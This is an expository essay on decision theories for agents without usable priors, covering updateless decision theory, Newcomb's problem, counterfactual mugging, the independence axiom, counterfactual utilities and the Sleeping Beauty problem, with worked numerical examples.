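# Decision theories for agents that cannot rely on prior probabilities

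## What a prior does in a decision, and why an agent may lack one

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is not certain what its choices will lead to. The agent may be a person, a firm or a machine. In the standard theory, it needs a utility function, which gives every outcome a number for how much the agent wants it, and a *prior*, the probabilities it gives to possible worlds before it observes anything. But some agents have no prior, or have little reason to trust the one they have. Philosophers, mathematicians and computer scientists have developed several theories of how such agents could choose.

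### Expected utility

A grower has to choose between barley and rye. Barley is worth 100 to her in a wet year and 20 in a dry one, while rye is worth 60 in either. Her prior gives a wet year a probability of 0.6. The *expected utility* of an option is the sum of its utilities in the possible worlds, each multiplied by the probability of that world. Barley's expected utility is 0.6·100 + 0.4·20 = 68 and rye's is 60, so she plants barley. Without the prior, she could not calculate barley's expected utility. She would know that barley is better by 40 in a wet year and worse by 40 in a dry one, but not how much weight to give the gain against the loss. The prior provides those weights. If she thought a wet year less likely than a dry one, she would plant rye.

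Now suppose that she hears a forecast before planting. Forecasters predict a dry year before three in four dry years and one in four wet years. A dry forecast lowers her probability of a wet year from 0.6 to one third, so the expected utility of barley falls to about 47 and she switches to rye. She has started from a prior, revised it on the evidence, and taken the action that is best by the revised probabilities. AlephNeil (2010), in *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?*, calls this procedure "naive decision theory". An agent that follows it is *updateful*.

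She could also have chosen a *policy* in advance, which is a rule for what to do after each possible observation. With two forecasts and two crops, there are four policies. The best one by her prior is to plant barley after a wet forecast and rye after a dry one, which has an expected value of 74, compared with 68 for planting barley regardless. She would do the same if she waited for the forecast and updated. This is not a coincidence, but the two methods don't always agree. AlephNeil notes that they can differ when the agent forgets what it knew earlier, or when some mechanism in the world responds to the agent's strategy, whether or not the agent ever gets to carry it out.

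### Three problems with a predictor

Newcomb's problem, which goes back to a 1969 paper by the philosopher Robert Nozick, has a mechanism of the latter sort. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) describes an agent facing a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time has already put the million in the opaque box if and only if she predicted that the agent would take only that box.

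Causal decision theorists, who judge an act by its effects, take both boxes because their choice cannot change whether the million is already in place, and taking both gets them an extra $1,000 either way. Evidential decision theorists, who judge an act by what it indicates about the world, take one. If dollars stand for utility, they calculate the expected value of taking one box as 0.99·1,000,000 = $990,000, and of taking both as 0.99·1,000 + 0.01·1,001,000 = $11,000.

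In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the agent can see into both boxes. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) has the predictor fill the second box if and only if she predicts that the agent would take only that box *upon seeing it full*. If she instead had to predict the agent's actual choice, she would always be wrong about an agent who takes only the second box when it is empty and both boxes when it is full. A prediction of what the agent would do after a given observation is about the agent's rule, so the agent cannot make it false by reacting to what it sees.

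Evidential and causal decision theorists now both take two boxes, since they can see whether the million is there and their choice gives them no further evidence about it. The predictor usually foresees this and leaves the second box empty, so they average $11,000. An agent who had committed beforehand to leaving the thousand whenever she saw that the second box was full would average $990,010, including $10 from the 1% of cases in which she finds it empty and takes the thousand. Either theorist would make this commitment if offered it before the prediction.

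*Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) describes a case in which the agent sees no reward when it decides. A perfectly honest predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. The coin has landed tails, and the agent learns of the game only after the toss, so it could not commit in advance. It will never meet Omega again.

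| Policy | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | +$10,000 | −$100 |
| Refuse when asked | $0 | $0 |

Before the toss, the expected value of paying is 0.5·10,000 − 0.5·100 = $4,950, and that of refusing is $0. An updateful agent that has seen tails assigns probability 0 to heads, so it values paying at −$100 and refusing at $0, and it refuses.

A reader of Nesov's post defended paying by imagining that Omega comes back a moment later and says it would have handed over $10,000 if its simulation of the agent had not refused. One would then wish to be the sort of person who pays, which means paying when the time comes. Another reader answered that the two cases are no longer equally probable, because the coin has already landed. Both readers calculate correctly from their own probabilities, but they disagree about whether a world that the agent now knows to be unreal should keep the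 weight it had before.

Refusing does make the agent's choices inconsistent over time. *Updateless Decision Theory* (2025), an entry in the wiki of LessWrong, the discussion forum where much of this theory first appeared, points out that causal and evidential decision theorists refuse to pay when Omega asks, yet would have agreed to pay if someone had asked them early enough. For the causal theorist, that means before Omega takes the scan on which it bases its prediction, because only then can her commitment affect the scan. The evidential theorist will still commit after the scan, provided she has not yet seen the coin.

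### Updateless decision theory

*Updateless decision theory* (UDT) is the theory that an agent should follow the policy that is best by its prior, whatever it later observes. In symbols, the agent chooses the policy π that maximises

Σ_w P(w) · U(w, π),

where w runs over the possible worlds, P(w) is the prior probability of w, and U(w, π) is the utility of what happens in w if the agent's policy is π. The second argument of U does the work. In the counterfactual mugging the payoff in the heads world depends on what π prescribes for tails, and the formula counts that payoff at its full prior weight. UDT agents therefore pay Omega, and for the same reason they take one box in the transparent Newcomb problem.

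Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, first proposed the idea, in a form that differs slightly from the formula above. His agent is an algorithm that receives an input, works out how the worlds it cares about would run for each output it might return, and returns the output with the highest expected utility. It never sets the probability of a world to zero because of what it has seen. Observations still guide its answers, because its policy refers to them. In Dai's example, someone draws balls one by one from an urn that starts with five red and five white, and before each draw the agent states the probability that the ball will be red. Under a scoring rule that rewards accurate probabilities, the agent does best by stating the share of red balls among those left, as an updateful agent would.

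This first version is now called UDT 1.0, and Dai himself found a flaw in it. The LessWrong entry illustrates the flaw with an agent that sees the result of a coin toss and must name either $10 or $20. A simulation checks what the agent would have named on seeing the other face. If the two answers match, the agent gets the sum it named; otherwise it gets nothing. A UDT 1.0 agent that sees heads optimises only its answer to heads, so it must guess what it would have answered to tails. Suppose it treats the two answers as independent and assigns probability q to the other answer being $20. Naming $20 is then worth 20q and naming $10 is worth 10(1 − q), so it names $10 whenever q is below one third. If q is below one third for both faces, the agent gets $10, when naming $20 on both would have earned it $20.

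UDT 1.1, the formula with π above, fixes this by having the agent choose its whole policy at once. As McAllister (2011) explains in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, a UDT 1.0 agent computes an expected utility for each output, given the input it has received. A UDT 1.1 agent computes one for each complete mapping from inputs to outputs before it looks at any input, and then applies the best mapping. In the coin example there are four mappings, worth $20, $10, $0 and $0, and the agent can compare them without guessing about itself.

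### How much rests on the prior

The figure of $4,950 depends on giving heads and tails a probability of 0.5 each. The post *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* (2009) asks where these probabilities come from. Omega says the coin is fair, but Nesov also stipulates that it is deterministic, so that it lands tails in practically every branch of physical reality. The 0.5 is then only the probability the agent would have assigned before it knew the result. If its prior had given heads a probability p, paying would have been worth 10,000p − 100(1 − p), which is positive only when p is above 1/101. An agent built after the toss, with the result already in its prior, refuses to pay Omega under UDT as well.

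The decision depends on more than the prior for the coin. Another reader of Nesov's post introduced a second predictor, No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega and asks for nothing. Let p now be the prior probability of meeting No-mega and 1 − p that of meeting Omega. A policy of paying is worth 4,950(1 − p) and a policy of refusing is worth 10,000p, so paying is better only when p is below 99/299, or about one third. An updateful agent can disregard No-mega once it has met Omega, but an updateless agent must still count the money No-mega would have paid at its prior weight, just as it counts the heads world. Defenders of paying replied that No-mega is much less likely than Omega, which may well be true but is a claim about the prior.

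A bad prior therefore does more lasting damage to an updateless agent than to an updateful one. The grower who started with a poor estimate of the weather can correct it over the years, and soon her first guess hardly matters. When a UDT agent decides whether to accept a loss for a benefit in a world it has already ruled out, it uses the weight it gave that world at the start, which later evidence does not revise. So it is a serious problem if an agent has no usable prior at all, which can happen in at least four ways.

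### Four ways to lack a prior

An agent may have no basis for a prior over the predictors it might meet, whereas the probabilities for a fair coin are known. One participant in the argument over No-mega expected to meet neither predictor but could not rule out fallible human counterparts of either, so he declined to commit himself either way. Spreading probability evenly over the possibilities does not help much, because there is more than one way to do it. Suppose an urn holds ten balls, each red or white, in an unknown mixture. If every ball is as likely to be red as white, independently of the rest, the chance that all ten are red is 1 in 1,024. If each of the eleven possible numbers of red balls is equally likely, the chance is 1 in 11. Both priors spread probability evenly, so an agent that has to bet on the urn needs some other reason to prefer one.

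Another problem arises when the agent is part of a world too large for it to model. Dai treats the physical universe as a program that runs the agent's decision algorithm as a subroutine, and the prior as a distribution over such programs. But an agent that is a small part of a universe cannot trace the whole history of even one candidate in detail. If the true world is missing from its list of candidates, evidence cannot correct the omission, because updating never raises a probability from zero. The agent would also have to assign probabilities to its own actions. Yudkowsky and Soares remark that evidential decision theory leads to one-boxing in Newcomb's problem unless the agent is certain beforehand that it will take both boxes. In that case, the probability of finding the million given that it takes one box is undefined, so the agent cannot compare its options.

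A prior over worlds does not tell an agent which of several copies it is. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, experimenters wake a sleeper once or twice depending on a coin flip. She remembers no earlier waking and must say how probable it is that the coin landed heads. AlephNeil gives a recipe that yields one third, but concedes that another, which picks a run of the experiment at random and then a waking within it, yields one half. One of his readers went further and held that such probabilities depend on the agent's preferences. The counterfactual mugging can also become a problem about copies. If Omega predicts by simulation, the agent that hears the request for $100 may be the simulated one, and its answer would then determine whether the real agent receives $10,000. According to the LessWrong entry, an agent that takes this possibility seriously can reach the UDT answer by causal or evidential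 reasoning. It would first have to decide how likely it is to be the simulation, and the description of the problem does not determine that probability.

Finally, an agent can be uncertain about mathematical facts that could not have been otherwise, such as whether the trillionth digit of π is even or odd. The ordinary rules of probability give every mathematical truth a probability of 1, so an agent that has not calculated the digit cannot both follow those rules and express its uncertainty. UDT agents face this problem constantly, because what would happen if their own algorithm returned one output instead of another is a mathematical question. Dai called handling such uncertainty an open problem and used a "mathematical intuition subroutine" as a placeholder for a solution. McAllister's formal statement keeps the placeholder. It requires a function that returns probabilities for the ways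 the worlds might run, but does not specify how to compute it. Logical induction, a method published in 2016, assigns probabilities to unproved mathematical statements and improves them as it computes, but the LessWrong entry still lists logical uncertainty as a part of UDT that lacks a proper formal treatment.

Theorists have responded to the lack of a prior in four ways. Some drop separate probabilities and have the agent rank combinations of outcomes, one for each possible world, by utility alone. Others have the agent choose based on what it can prove about the consequences of its actions. A third group replaces the single prior with a set of probability distributions, called a credal set, and has the agent guard against the worst of them. The rest treat rival hypotheses about the world as parties bargaining over which policy the agent will follow.

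## Ranking combined outcomes by utility alone

An agent that chooses a whole policy in advance can do without a prior if it can rank the policies' *combined outcomes*. A policy's combined outcome is a list of what happens in every possible world if the agent follows that policy. The agent chooses the policy whose list it likes best. UDT with a prior ranks the lists by expected utility. A *utility-only* theory lets the agent rank them directly, by expected utility or any other method.

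The best argument for ranking combined outcomes by utility alone comes from UDT itself. An updateful agent's probabilities change as it learns, whereas the weights a UDT agent gives to possible worlds stay as fixed as its utility function. If evidence cannot change these weights, there is little reason to call them beliefs, and the agent might as well count them among its preferences. An agent may also have preferences where it has no probabilities. For example, someone can prefer a modest income in every possible world to riches in one and ruin in another without any idea how probable ruin is.

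### Dai's lists of histories

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai represents the candidate worlds as programs P1, P2, P3 and so on. A combined outcome is a vector ⟨E1, E2, E3, …⟩, where each Ei is the complete execution history of Pi. The agent's utility function applies to the whole vector. If the agent's preferences about each program don't depend on what happens in the others, Dai says, a probability distribution over programs and a utility function on single histories can represent them. In general the preferences may not be independent in this way, and then only a utility function on whole vectors can represent them.

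Dai also suggests that a general decision theory should by default allow for the physicist Max Tegmark's hypothesis that every mathematical structure exists physically. Under that hypothesis, all the programs run, so it makes no sense to ask for the probability that P1 rather than P2 is the real one. An agent can still prefer some combinations of histories to others.

His 2009 theory does keep probabilities for mathematical uncertainty. The agent forms a distribution P_Y over the vectors that might result from an output Y, and chooses the output that maximises

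Σ P_Y(⟨E1, E2, …⟩) · U(⟨E1, E2, …⟩).

His own solution to the counterfactual mugging also gives each side of the coin a weight of 0.5, so it stays within the special case in which preferences can be separated into probabilities and utilities.

Vladimir Slepnev, who writes on LessWrong as cousin_it, described the version of UDT he uses as having no probabilities, "only a utility function over combined outcomes". He thought that other contributors overestimated how useful probabilities are. He remarked that the coin in the Sleeping Beauty problem can have different "probabilities" depending on the agent's utility function.

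### The counterfactual mugging as a choice between pairs

The counterfactual mugging has two possible worlds, so each policy gives a pair of payoffs, one for heads and one for tails. Paying gives (10,000; −100) and refusing gives (0; 0). Paying is better on heads and worse on tails, so both policies are Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy does better in one world without doing worse in the other. An agent that merely prefers more money in every world cannot decide between them. It needs one of the many possible rules for trading one world off against the other.

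| How the agent ranks pairs | Paying | Refusing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, with weight 0.5 on each world | 4,950 | 0 | Pay |
| Smaller member | −100 | 0 | Refuse |
| Larger member | 10,000 | 0 | Pay |
| Tails member only | −100 | 0 | Refuse |

With a weighted sum, the agent pays whenever the weight on heads exceeds 1/101, the same threshold as for a prior. It refuses if it ranks pairs by their smaller member. It also refuses if it looks only at the tails member, like an updateful agent that has seen the coin. Intermediate rules add the two members and subtract k times the gap between them. At k = 0 this is a plain sum, and at k = 1 it is twice the smaller member. Paying scores 9,900 − 10,100k, so the agent pays unless k is above about 0.98, close to the value at which only the smaller member counts.

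All of these agents are updateless, because each fixes its ranking before the toss and keeps to it on seeing tails. Some pay Omega and others refuse, because the choice depends on which ranking an agent uses, not just on its decision to rank combined outcomes. An agent that had no good reason to choose one prior over another now needs a good reason to choose a particular ranking.

If the predictor in Newcomb's problem never errs, each policy has only one possible result, $1,000,000 for taking one box and $1,000 for taking both, so any agent that prefers more money takes one box. If the predictor can err, each policy's list needs two entries, the first for a correct prediction and the second for a mistaken one. One-boxing gives (1,000,000; 0) and two-boxing gives (1,000; 1,001,000). An agent that uses a weighted sum takes one box if it puts more than 0.5005 on a correct prediction, while an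 agent that compares only the worse result of each policy takes both. The predictor's record of being right 99% of the time affects the choice only if the agent turns that record into a weight.

### The independence axiom

The *independence axiom* requires that preferences about one possible world not depend on what happens in the others. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded the modern theory of expected utility in the 1940s, stated it for lotteries. If you prefer A to B, you must also prefer a lottery that gives A with probability α and C otherwise to the same lottery with B in place of A. The economist Paul Samuelson defended the axiom by arguing that because a coin cannot land both heads and tails, what you would get on tails should not affect your choice between prizes on heads.

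Independence allows a ranking of lists to be split into probabilities and utilities. Suppose the agent can also rank policies that randomise, and that its ranking is complete, transitive and continuous. If the ranking also satisfies independence, meaning that mixing two policies with the same third policy never reverses the agent's preference between them, then there is a function v_w for each world w such that the agent ranks policies by the sum of v_w over all worlds. We can then write each v_w as a probability P(w) multiplied by a utility function u_w.

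But we can separate probability from utility in many ways. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (Koch, Imai and Strzalecki, 2026) restates the classical result that such choices reveal only the products of the two. An agent that gives heads a probability of 0.5 and values a dollar at 1 in either world will choose exactly as it would if it gave heads a probability of 0.1 and valued a dollar at 5 on heads and 5/9 on tails. To determine the probabilities, we must also assume that a dollar is worth the same in every world. A participant in *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?*, a 2009 LessWrong discussion, made the same point about preferences in general and asked why people use the particular split they do.

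Separating probabilities from utilities has a practical advantage. With twenty possible worlds and ten possible outcomes in each, there are 10^20 lists of outcomes to rank. An agent that satisfies independence and values each outcome the same in every world needs only twenty probabilities and ten utilities. An agent that gives up independence needs some other rule to avoid ranking every list.

Paying Omega is consistent with the independence axiom. The payoff on heads depends on the agent's policy for tails, but the axiom concerns only preferences, not links between what happens in the two worlds. An agent that weights heads and tails equally and adds up the dollars satisfies the axiom and pays. *On The Independence Axiom*, a 2026 post that argues for dropping the axiom, cites work on updateless decision theory as a sign that the most reflectively stable agents may be those that violate it.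 The counterfactual mugging does not show this, but it does weaken Samuelson's defence. By his reasoning, once the coin has landed tails, the agent should ignore heads and refuse, so anyone who pays needs a different argument for independence.

### A taste for mixtures

An agent violates the axiom only if it cares about the combination itself. Dai imagines a choice between three boxes. Two are transparent and free, one holding an apple and the other an orange. The third is opaque, costs a penny, and holds an apple or an orange depending on a coin flip. He adds that the universe ends as soon as you have eaten the fruit, so that a balanced diet doesn't matter.

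Suppose the coin puts an apple in the opaque box on heads and an orange on tails. If an apple is worth the same in every world, and so is an orange, the opaque box is worth an average of the two minus a penny. That is always less than the better of the free boxes, so nobody who maximises expected utility in this way will buy it. A utility-only agent instead compares what each box gives on heads and tails together, which is (apple, apple) or (orange, orange) for the free boxes and (apple, orange) for the opaque box. It may like the mixed pair best, perhaps because it wants each fruit to be eaten in some possible world. In Dai's view, nobody could then say that the agent has a belief about which of the two worlds is real.

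In *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?*, Dai explains that under independence, if you prefer an apple to an orange on heads when tails gives you an apple, you must also prefer it when tails gives you an orange. He then admits that his example is technically wrong. It does have a gap, since an agent could satisfy independence and still buy the opaque box if it preferred apples in the heads world and oranges in the tails world. We can close the gap by supposing that the agent also prefers (orange, apple) to two of the same fruit. It then wants an apple on heads if tails gives it an orange, and an orange on heads if tails gives it an apple. No pair of separate utility functions for the two worlds can produce both preferences.

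One reader objected that anyone with a penny could toss it to choose between the free boxes and keep the money. But an agent that does this still prefers a mixture to either fruit, so it still violates the axiom.

A more serious worry is that a trader could exploit such an agent. Suppose it buys the opaque box and finds an apple. For another penny, the trader offers to take the apple back and flip a new coin to decide which fruit the agent gets. An updateful agent compares a certain apple with a new mixture and pays again, and it keeps paying as long as the offers continue. An updateless agent still counts the world in which the first coin landed the other way and brought an orange, so it already has the mixture it wanted and has no reason to pay again. *On The Independence Axiom* claims that dropping the axiom does not make an agent exploitable, and in this case that is true provided the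 agent is updateless.

### Two rooms and three buttons

Dai's other example is about places within a single world. You are copied in your sleep, and you and your copy wake in identical rooms with buttons that dispense vaccines. A reader restated it as a game. Two people sit in rooms numbered 1 and 2, and neither knows which room they are in. Each has buttons marked "1", "2" and "my room number". If their buttons select different numbers, both get $100. Otherwise they get nothing.

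Suppose that the two players reason alike, as a person and her copy would, and therefore press the same button. Pressing "1" gives the list (1, 1), pressing "2" gives (2, 2), and pressing "my room number" gives (1, 2). Only (1, 2) earns money, so "my room number" is obviously the right choice. But a player can't reach that choice by evaluating each room separately, because the value of a 1 in her own room depends on the number in the other room. She therefore has no utility to multiply by the probability of being in room 1. If she instead assigns a utility to the combined result for both rooms, that utility is the same whichever room she is in, so the probability makes no difference.

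Dai concluded that the probability of being at one location rather than another still needs a practical meaning, a question that also arises in the Sleeping Beauty problem. But the game does not violate independence between possible worlds. An ordinary expected-utility maximiser who assigns utilities to whole worlds will also press "my room number", because each player gets $100 in the resulting world and nothing in the alternatives. The game counts only against dividing a world into places and giving each place its own utility. Of Dai's two examples, only the fruit example challenges independence between possible worlds.

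### Describing the outcomes more finely

Defenders of independence can reply that the fruit example describes its outcomes too coarsely. They can say that an orange you might have missed is a different outcome from an orange you were certain to get. The philosopher John Broome recommends this strategy in general, arguing that if some property makes it rational to value an outcome differently, that property belongs in the description of the outcome.

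In the box example, we can give a fruit utility 1 if the other side of the coin would have brought a different fruit, and 0 if it would have brought the same one. With equal probabilities, each mixed list has an expected utility of 0.5·1 + 0.5·1 = 1 and each uniform list has 0, so the agent maximises expected utility after all. But these values are the same for any other probabilities, such as 0.9 and 0.1, so under this redescription the probabilities no longer affect the choice.

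The same trick works for every ranking that a utility function U can represent. If each entry's description includes the whole list, and the entry's utility is defined as U of the list, then the expected utility is also U of the list, because the probabilities add up to 1. Even the agent that refuses Omega because it looks only at the smaller member of each pair therefore counts as an expected-utility maximiser. If the axiom permits every such ranking, we can't tell whether an agent has a prior from the fact that it satisfies the axiom.

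Describing outcomes this way also conflicts with an assumption we need to apply independence, that we can change what happens in one world while leaving the rest alone. If "an apple, with an orange on the other side" is a single outcome, we cannot assign it to heads while leaving an apple on tails, because the description would be false. Bradley and Stefánsson (2015), in *Counterfactual Desirability*, note that Broome himself saw a tension between his proposal and an assumption of this kind in the statistician Leonard Savage's expected-utility theory.

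Broome therefore also requires independently plausible principles for deciding which differences may enter the description. This requirement keeps the axiom from becoming empty, but makes its force depend on a judgement about what an agent may reasonably care about. It is hard to say what property of the fruit would qualify when the universe ends after the first bite, though other cases have more obvious candidates.

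### Caring about what could have been

Suppose Ann and Bob have equal claims to the only available kidney. Many people would rather toss a coin than give it to either patient outright. The economist Peter Diamond raised this kind of case in 1967. It has the same structure as the opaque box, and here the reason for wanting a mixture is fairness. If "Ann gets the kidney" and "Bob gets the kidney" each have one fixed utility, the utility of the coin toss is an average of the two, so it cannot be higher than both.

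Bradley and Stefánsson treat this case together with a better-known one from the economist Maurice Allais. In their version of Allais's case, people choose between lotteries with a hundred equally likely tickets.

| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | £0 | £2,500 | £2,400 |
| L2 | £2,400 | £2,400 | £2,400 |
| L3 | £0 | £2,500 | £0 |
| L4 | £2,400 | £2,400 | £0 |

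People tend to prefer L2 to L1 but L3 to L4. Tickets 35–100 pay the same in L1 as in L2, and the same in L3 as in L4, so under independence they should not affect either choice. On tickets 1–34, L1 is identical to L3 and L2 is identical to L4, so the two preferences are inconsistent. A common explanation is regret. Winning nothing with L1 is painful because you could have had £2,400 for certain, whereas with L3 you would probably have won nothing anyway.

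To represent both cases, Bradley and Stefánsson extend a theory by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, in which the desirability of a proposition is the average utility of the ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities. Their basic possibilities are lists ⟨w, w1, …, wn⟩, where w is the actual world and each wi is the world that would be actual if a certain supposition held. The agent has a utility u and a probability p for every such list ω, and the desirability of a proposition X is

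Des(X) = Σ u(ω)·p(ω) / Prob(X),

with the sum running over the lists in which X is true. Now "Bob gets the kidney on heads, and Ann would have got it on tails" can have a desirability of 1, while "Bob gets it on heads, and would have got it on tails too" has 0. If the same values apply to Ann, the coin toss is worth 0.5·1 + 0.5·1 = 1 and giving the kidney to either patient outright is worth 0.

Samuelson's defence of independence conflates two ideas that Bradley and Stefánsson separate. The first, which they call *ethical actualism*, is that only what actually happens matters. The second is that the value of what would happen on heads does not depend on what would happen on tails. You can accept the second and reject the first, for instance if you think it good in itself that Bob would have got the kidney on tails, whoever gets it on heads. Bradley and Stefánsson prove that, in their framework,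 maximising expected utility requires strong versions of both.

Bradley and Stefánsson also prove that maximising expected utility requires facts to be probabilistically independent of what would have happened otherwise. This is implausible, because if a prize is in one of two boxes and you find yours empty, you can be sure you would have won with the other. They conclude that rationality does not require anyone to maximise expected utility. Part of this result depends on their unusually general definition, which applies the formula to vague descriptions of outcomes as well as complete ones. They reply that restricting the definition to complete descriptions would narrow their results but not refute them.

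Their framework can also describe someone who pays Omega without being updateless. After seeing tails, she gives heads a probability of zero, but she still cares about what would have happened. If a dollar she would have received counts for c times as much as a dollar she really has, she pays when 10,000c > 100, or c > 1/100. A UDT agent with a prior probability p for heads pays when p/(1 − p) > 1/100. The two conditions match if c = p/(1 − p), so this choice could not distinguish the two agents. For a fair coin, c is 1, so she cares as much about the money she would have had as about the money she has. Her c serves as a *caring measure*, which interprets probabilities as weights for how much an agent cares about each possible world.

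None of this helps an agent without probabilities, because Bradley and Stefánsson's agent needs a probability for each combination of what is true and what would have been true, which is more than an ordinary prior contains.

### Axioms on all potential outcomes

Statisticians have a more practical reason to care about unrealised outcomes. A doctor must choose between a standard treatment and an experimental drug. Each patient has two *potential outcomes*, one under each treatment, and the doctor will observe only one. If she takes "do no harm" seriously, she may think it worse to kill a patient who would have survived the standard treatment than to let a patient die when the drug would have saved them. Her utility then depends on her decision and on both potential outcomes.

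Critics have argued that such utilities are incoherent. Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil imagine a player of Russian roulette who must choose between a gun that kills with probability 1/6 and one that kills with probability 1/7. He scores 1 if he takes the more dangerous gun and survives when the safer one would have killed him, and 0.5 if he takes the safer gun and survives when the more dangerous one would have killed him. If the two results are independent, the expected score is 5/6·1/7 = 5/42 for the more dangerous gun and 0.5·6/7·1/6 = 3/42 for the safer one, so he takes the gun that is more likely to kill him.

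Koch and colleagues answer that the fault lies in this particular utility function. They use the same numbers to describe a judge who must either release a defendant or impose bail, where the bad outcome is a new arrest before trial. Bail leads to slightly fewer arrests overall. But it also causes the arrest of some defendants who would not have been arrested if released, and a judge who gives special weight to that harm may reasonably choose release. They think statisticians should not prescribe which utilities people have. Their position is consistent, but it gives a utility-only agent no grounds for objecting to the foolish player.

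Their main theorem applies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms to lotteries over complete descriptions, each of which includes the decision and all the potential outcomes. Preferences over these lotteries satisfy completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity if and only if the agent maximises the expected value of some utility function on the complete descriptions. This function is unique apart from its zero point and unit. The proof applies the original theorem directly to a larger set of outcomes, which makes it a systematic version of the strategy of finer description. Independence restricts how the agent compares lotteries over complete descriptions, but not how the parts of a description combine to determine its utility.

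This is how they resolve the Allais paradox. In the version they use, most people prefer a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. They take a utility function from regret theory that equals the money won plus 1 − exp(−λr), where r is the chosen option's payoff minus the other's. If the lotteries are independent and λ = 0.003, the certain $3,000 has a value of about 2,985 and the 80% chance of $4,000 about 1,580, while the 20% chance of $4,000 has a value of about −820 and the 25% chance of $3,000 about −23,664. These values match what people choose. But they also imply that winning nothing when the other option would have paid $4,000 feels more than forty times as bad as losing $4,000, so the example shows that Allais's preferences can be coherent but doesn't show that people evaluate lotteries this way.

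Dai's 2009 formula has the same structure. It also assigns probabilities and utilities to whole lists, and it lets the agent combine the entries however it likes. But each of Dai's lists records what happens in every possible world under a single decision, whereas Koch and colleagues' lists record what would happen to one person under each decision.

The 2026 theory relies on probabilities in two places. To evaluate a treatment, the doctor needs the joint distribution of the potential outcomes, that is, how often patients who would die under one treatment would survive under the other. She can never observe this directly, because each patient receives only one treatment. She does not need it if her utility is a sum of separate terms, one for each potential outcome, but then she cannot care about how the outcomes are combined. The axioms also refer to lotteries with stated probabilities, so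 an agent needs some known chances, such as those of a fair coin, to check whether its preferences satisfy them.

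## Sleeping Beauty and other problems of not knowing which copy one is

An agent can know the exact chances of a coin toss and still have no idea how probable it is that it is one copy of itself rather than another. One response is for the agent to keep its prior over possible worlds but do without *self-locating probabilities*, the probabilities of being a particular person, copy or moment within a world. The agent then has to use its utilities to settle whatever those probabilities would have settled.

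### One half or one third

Experimenters put Sleeping Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. They wake her on Monday without telling her the day, and she goes back to sleep that evening. If the coin landed heads, she never wakes again. If it landed tails, they give her a drug that erases her memory of Monday and wake her on Tuesday, again without telling her the day. When she wakes, how probable should she think heads is?

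Halfers say the probability of heads is 1/2. Beauty knew on Sunday that she would wake at least once, so she learns nothing about the coin by waking. If it landed tails, she could be in either awakening, and halfers split the probability of tails evenly between them. This gives Monday a probability of 3/4 and Tuesday 1/4. Thirders point out that she can't distinguish Monday after heads, Monday after tails and Tuesday after tails. They give each a probability of 1/3, so the probability of heads is 1/3.

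If someone now tells her that it is Monday, the thirder's probability for heads rises to 1/2 and the halfer's to 2/3. Under the ordinary rule for updating, the probability must rise, because the news eliminates a possibility in which the coin landed tails and none in which it landed heads. Many people would like to answer 1/2 both before and after the news, which the rule does not allow.

Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, argues that probability is the wrong tool here. Long-run frequencies do not help, because the idea of a frequency does not determine whether to count awakenings or experiments. If Beauty guesses tails every time she wakes, she is right in two thirds of her awakenings but in only half of the experiments.

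Her bets don't settle the question either. Suppose that at every awakening she can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails, and that she wants as much money as possible in total. A causal decision theorist considers only the coupon in front of her. An evidential decision theorist reasons that if the coin landed tails, she makes the same choice at both awakenings and so buys two coupons or none. The highest prices they will pay are as follows.

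| | Halfer | Thirder |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | £1/2 | £2/3 |
| Evidential | £2/3 | £4/5 |

If we see Beauty pay up to two thirds of a pound, we can't tell whether she is a causal thirder or an evidential halfer. Two thirds is also the limit she would have set on Sunday, so *Anthropics*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends one of these two pairings. The evidential thirder pays too much because she counts the second awakening twice, first when she raises the probability of tails to 2/3 and again when she doubles the gain.

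### The price of a coupon

Armstrong's *anthropic decision theory* starts from what halfers and thirders agree on: the chances of the coin, Beauty's utility function, the fact that her copies are identical, and ordinary decision theory for cases without copies. He then adds three principles. Under the most important, *anthropic diachronic consistency*, an agent can commit her later self to a decision if that self remembers the commitment and has the same preferences. On Sunday, Beauty can commit herself for both awakenings, but on Monday she can't commit herself for Tuesday because the drug will make her forget.

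So we can ask what she would decide on Sunday about coupons at price x. On heads she buys one and loses x. On tails she buys two and gains 1 − x on each. If the gains add up, perhaps because she will give all the money to the same cause, the expected value of buying is

½·(−x) + ½·2(1 − x) = 1 − 3x/2,

which is positive as long as x is below 2/3. If they don't add up, because she cares about how well she does on average per awakening, the expected value is

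½·(−x) + ½·(1 − x) = ½ − x,

and she buys only below 1/2.

Both versions of Beauty know the same facts and give heads and tails a probability of 0.5 each. One bets like a thirder and the other like a halfer because they disagree about whether two gains are better than one. If the seller tells her it is Monday, the Beauty who adds up her gains will pay up to 1/2. The one who averages them will pay no more than 1/3, because she spreads a gain on tails over two awakenings, so at price x it counts as only (1 − x)/2. These limits still match the probabilities that thirders and halfers, respectively, give to tails once they know it is Monday.

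Halfers also have to choose a reference class, the set of observers Beauty might have been, and their answers change when they enlarge it. Armstrong finds the same shift in an agent who cares about average welfare. If she includes n other people in the average, the most she will pay is (2 + 2n)/(4 + 3n), which is 1/2 when n is zero and approaches 2/3 as n grows. A halfer who adds the same n people to her reference class gives tails this same probability. It is easier to see why an agent might care about only some people than why she might have been only some of them.

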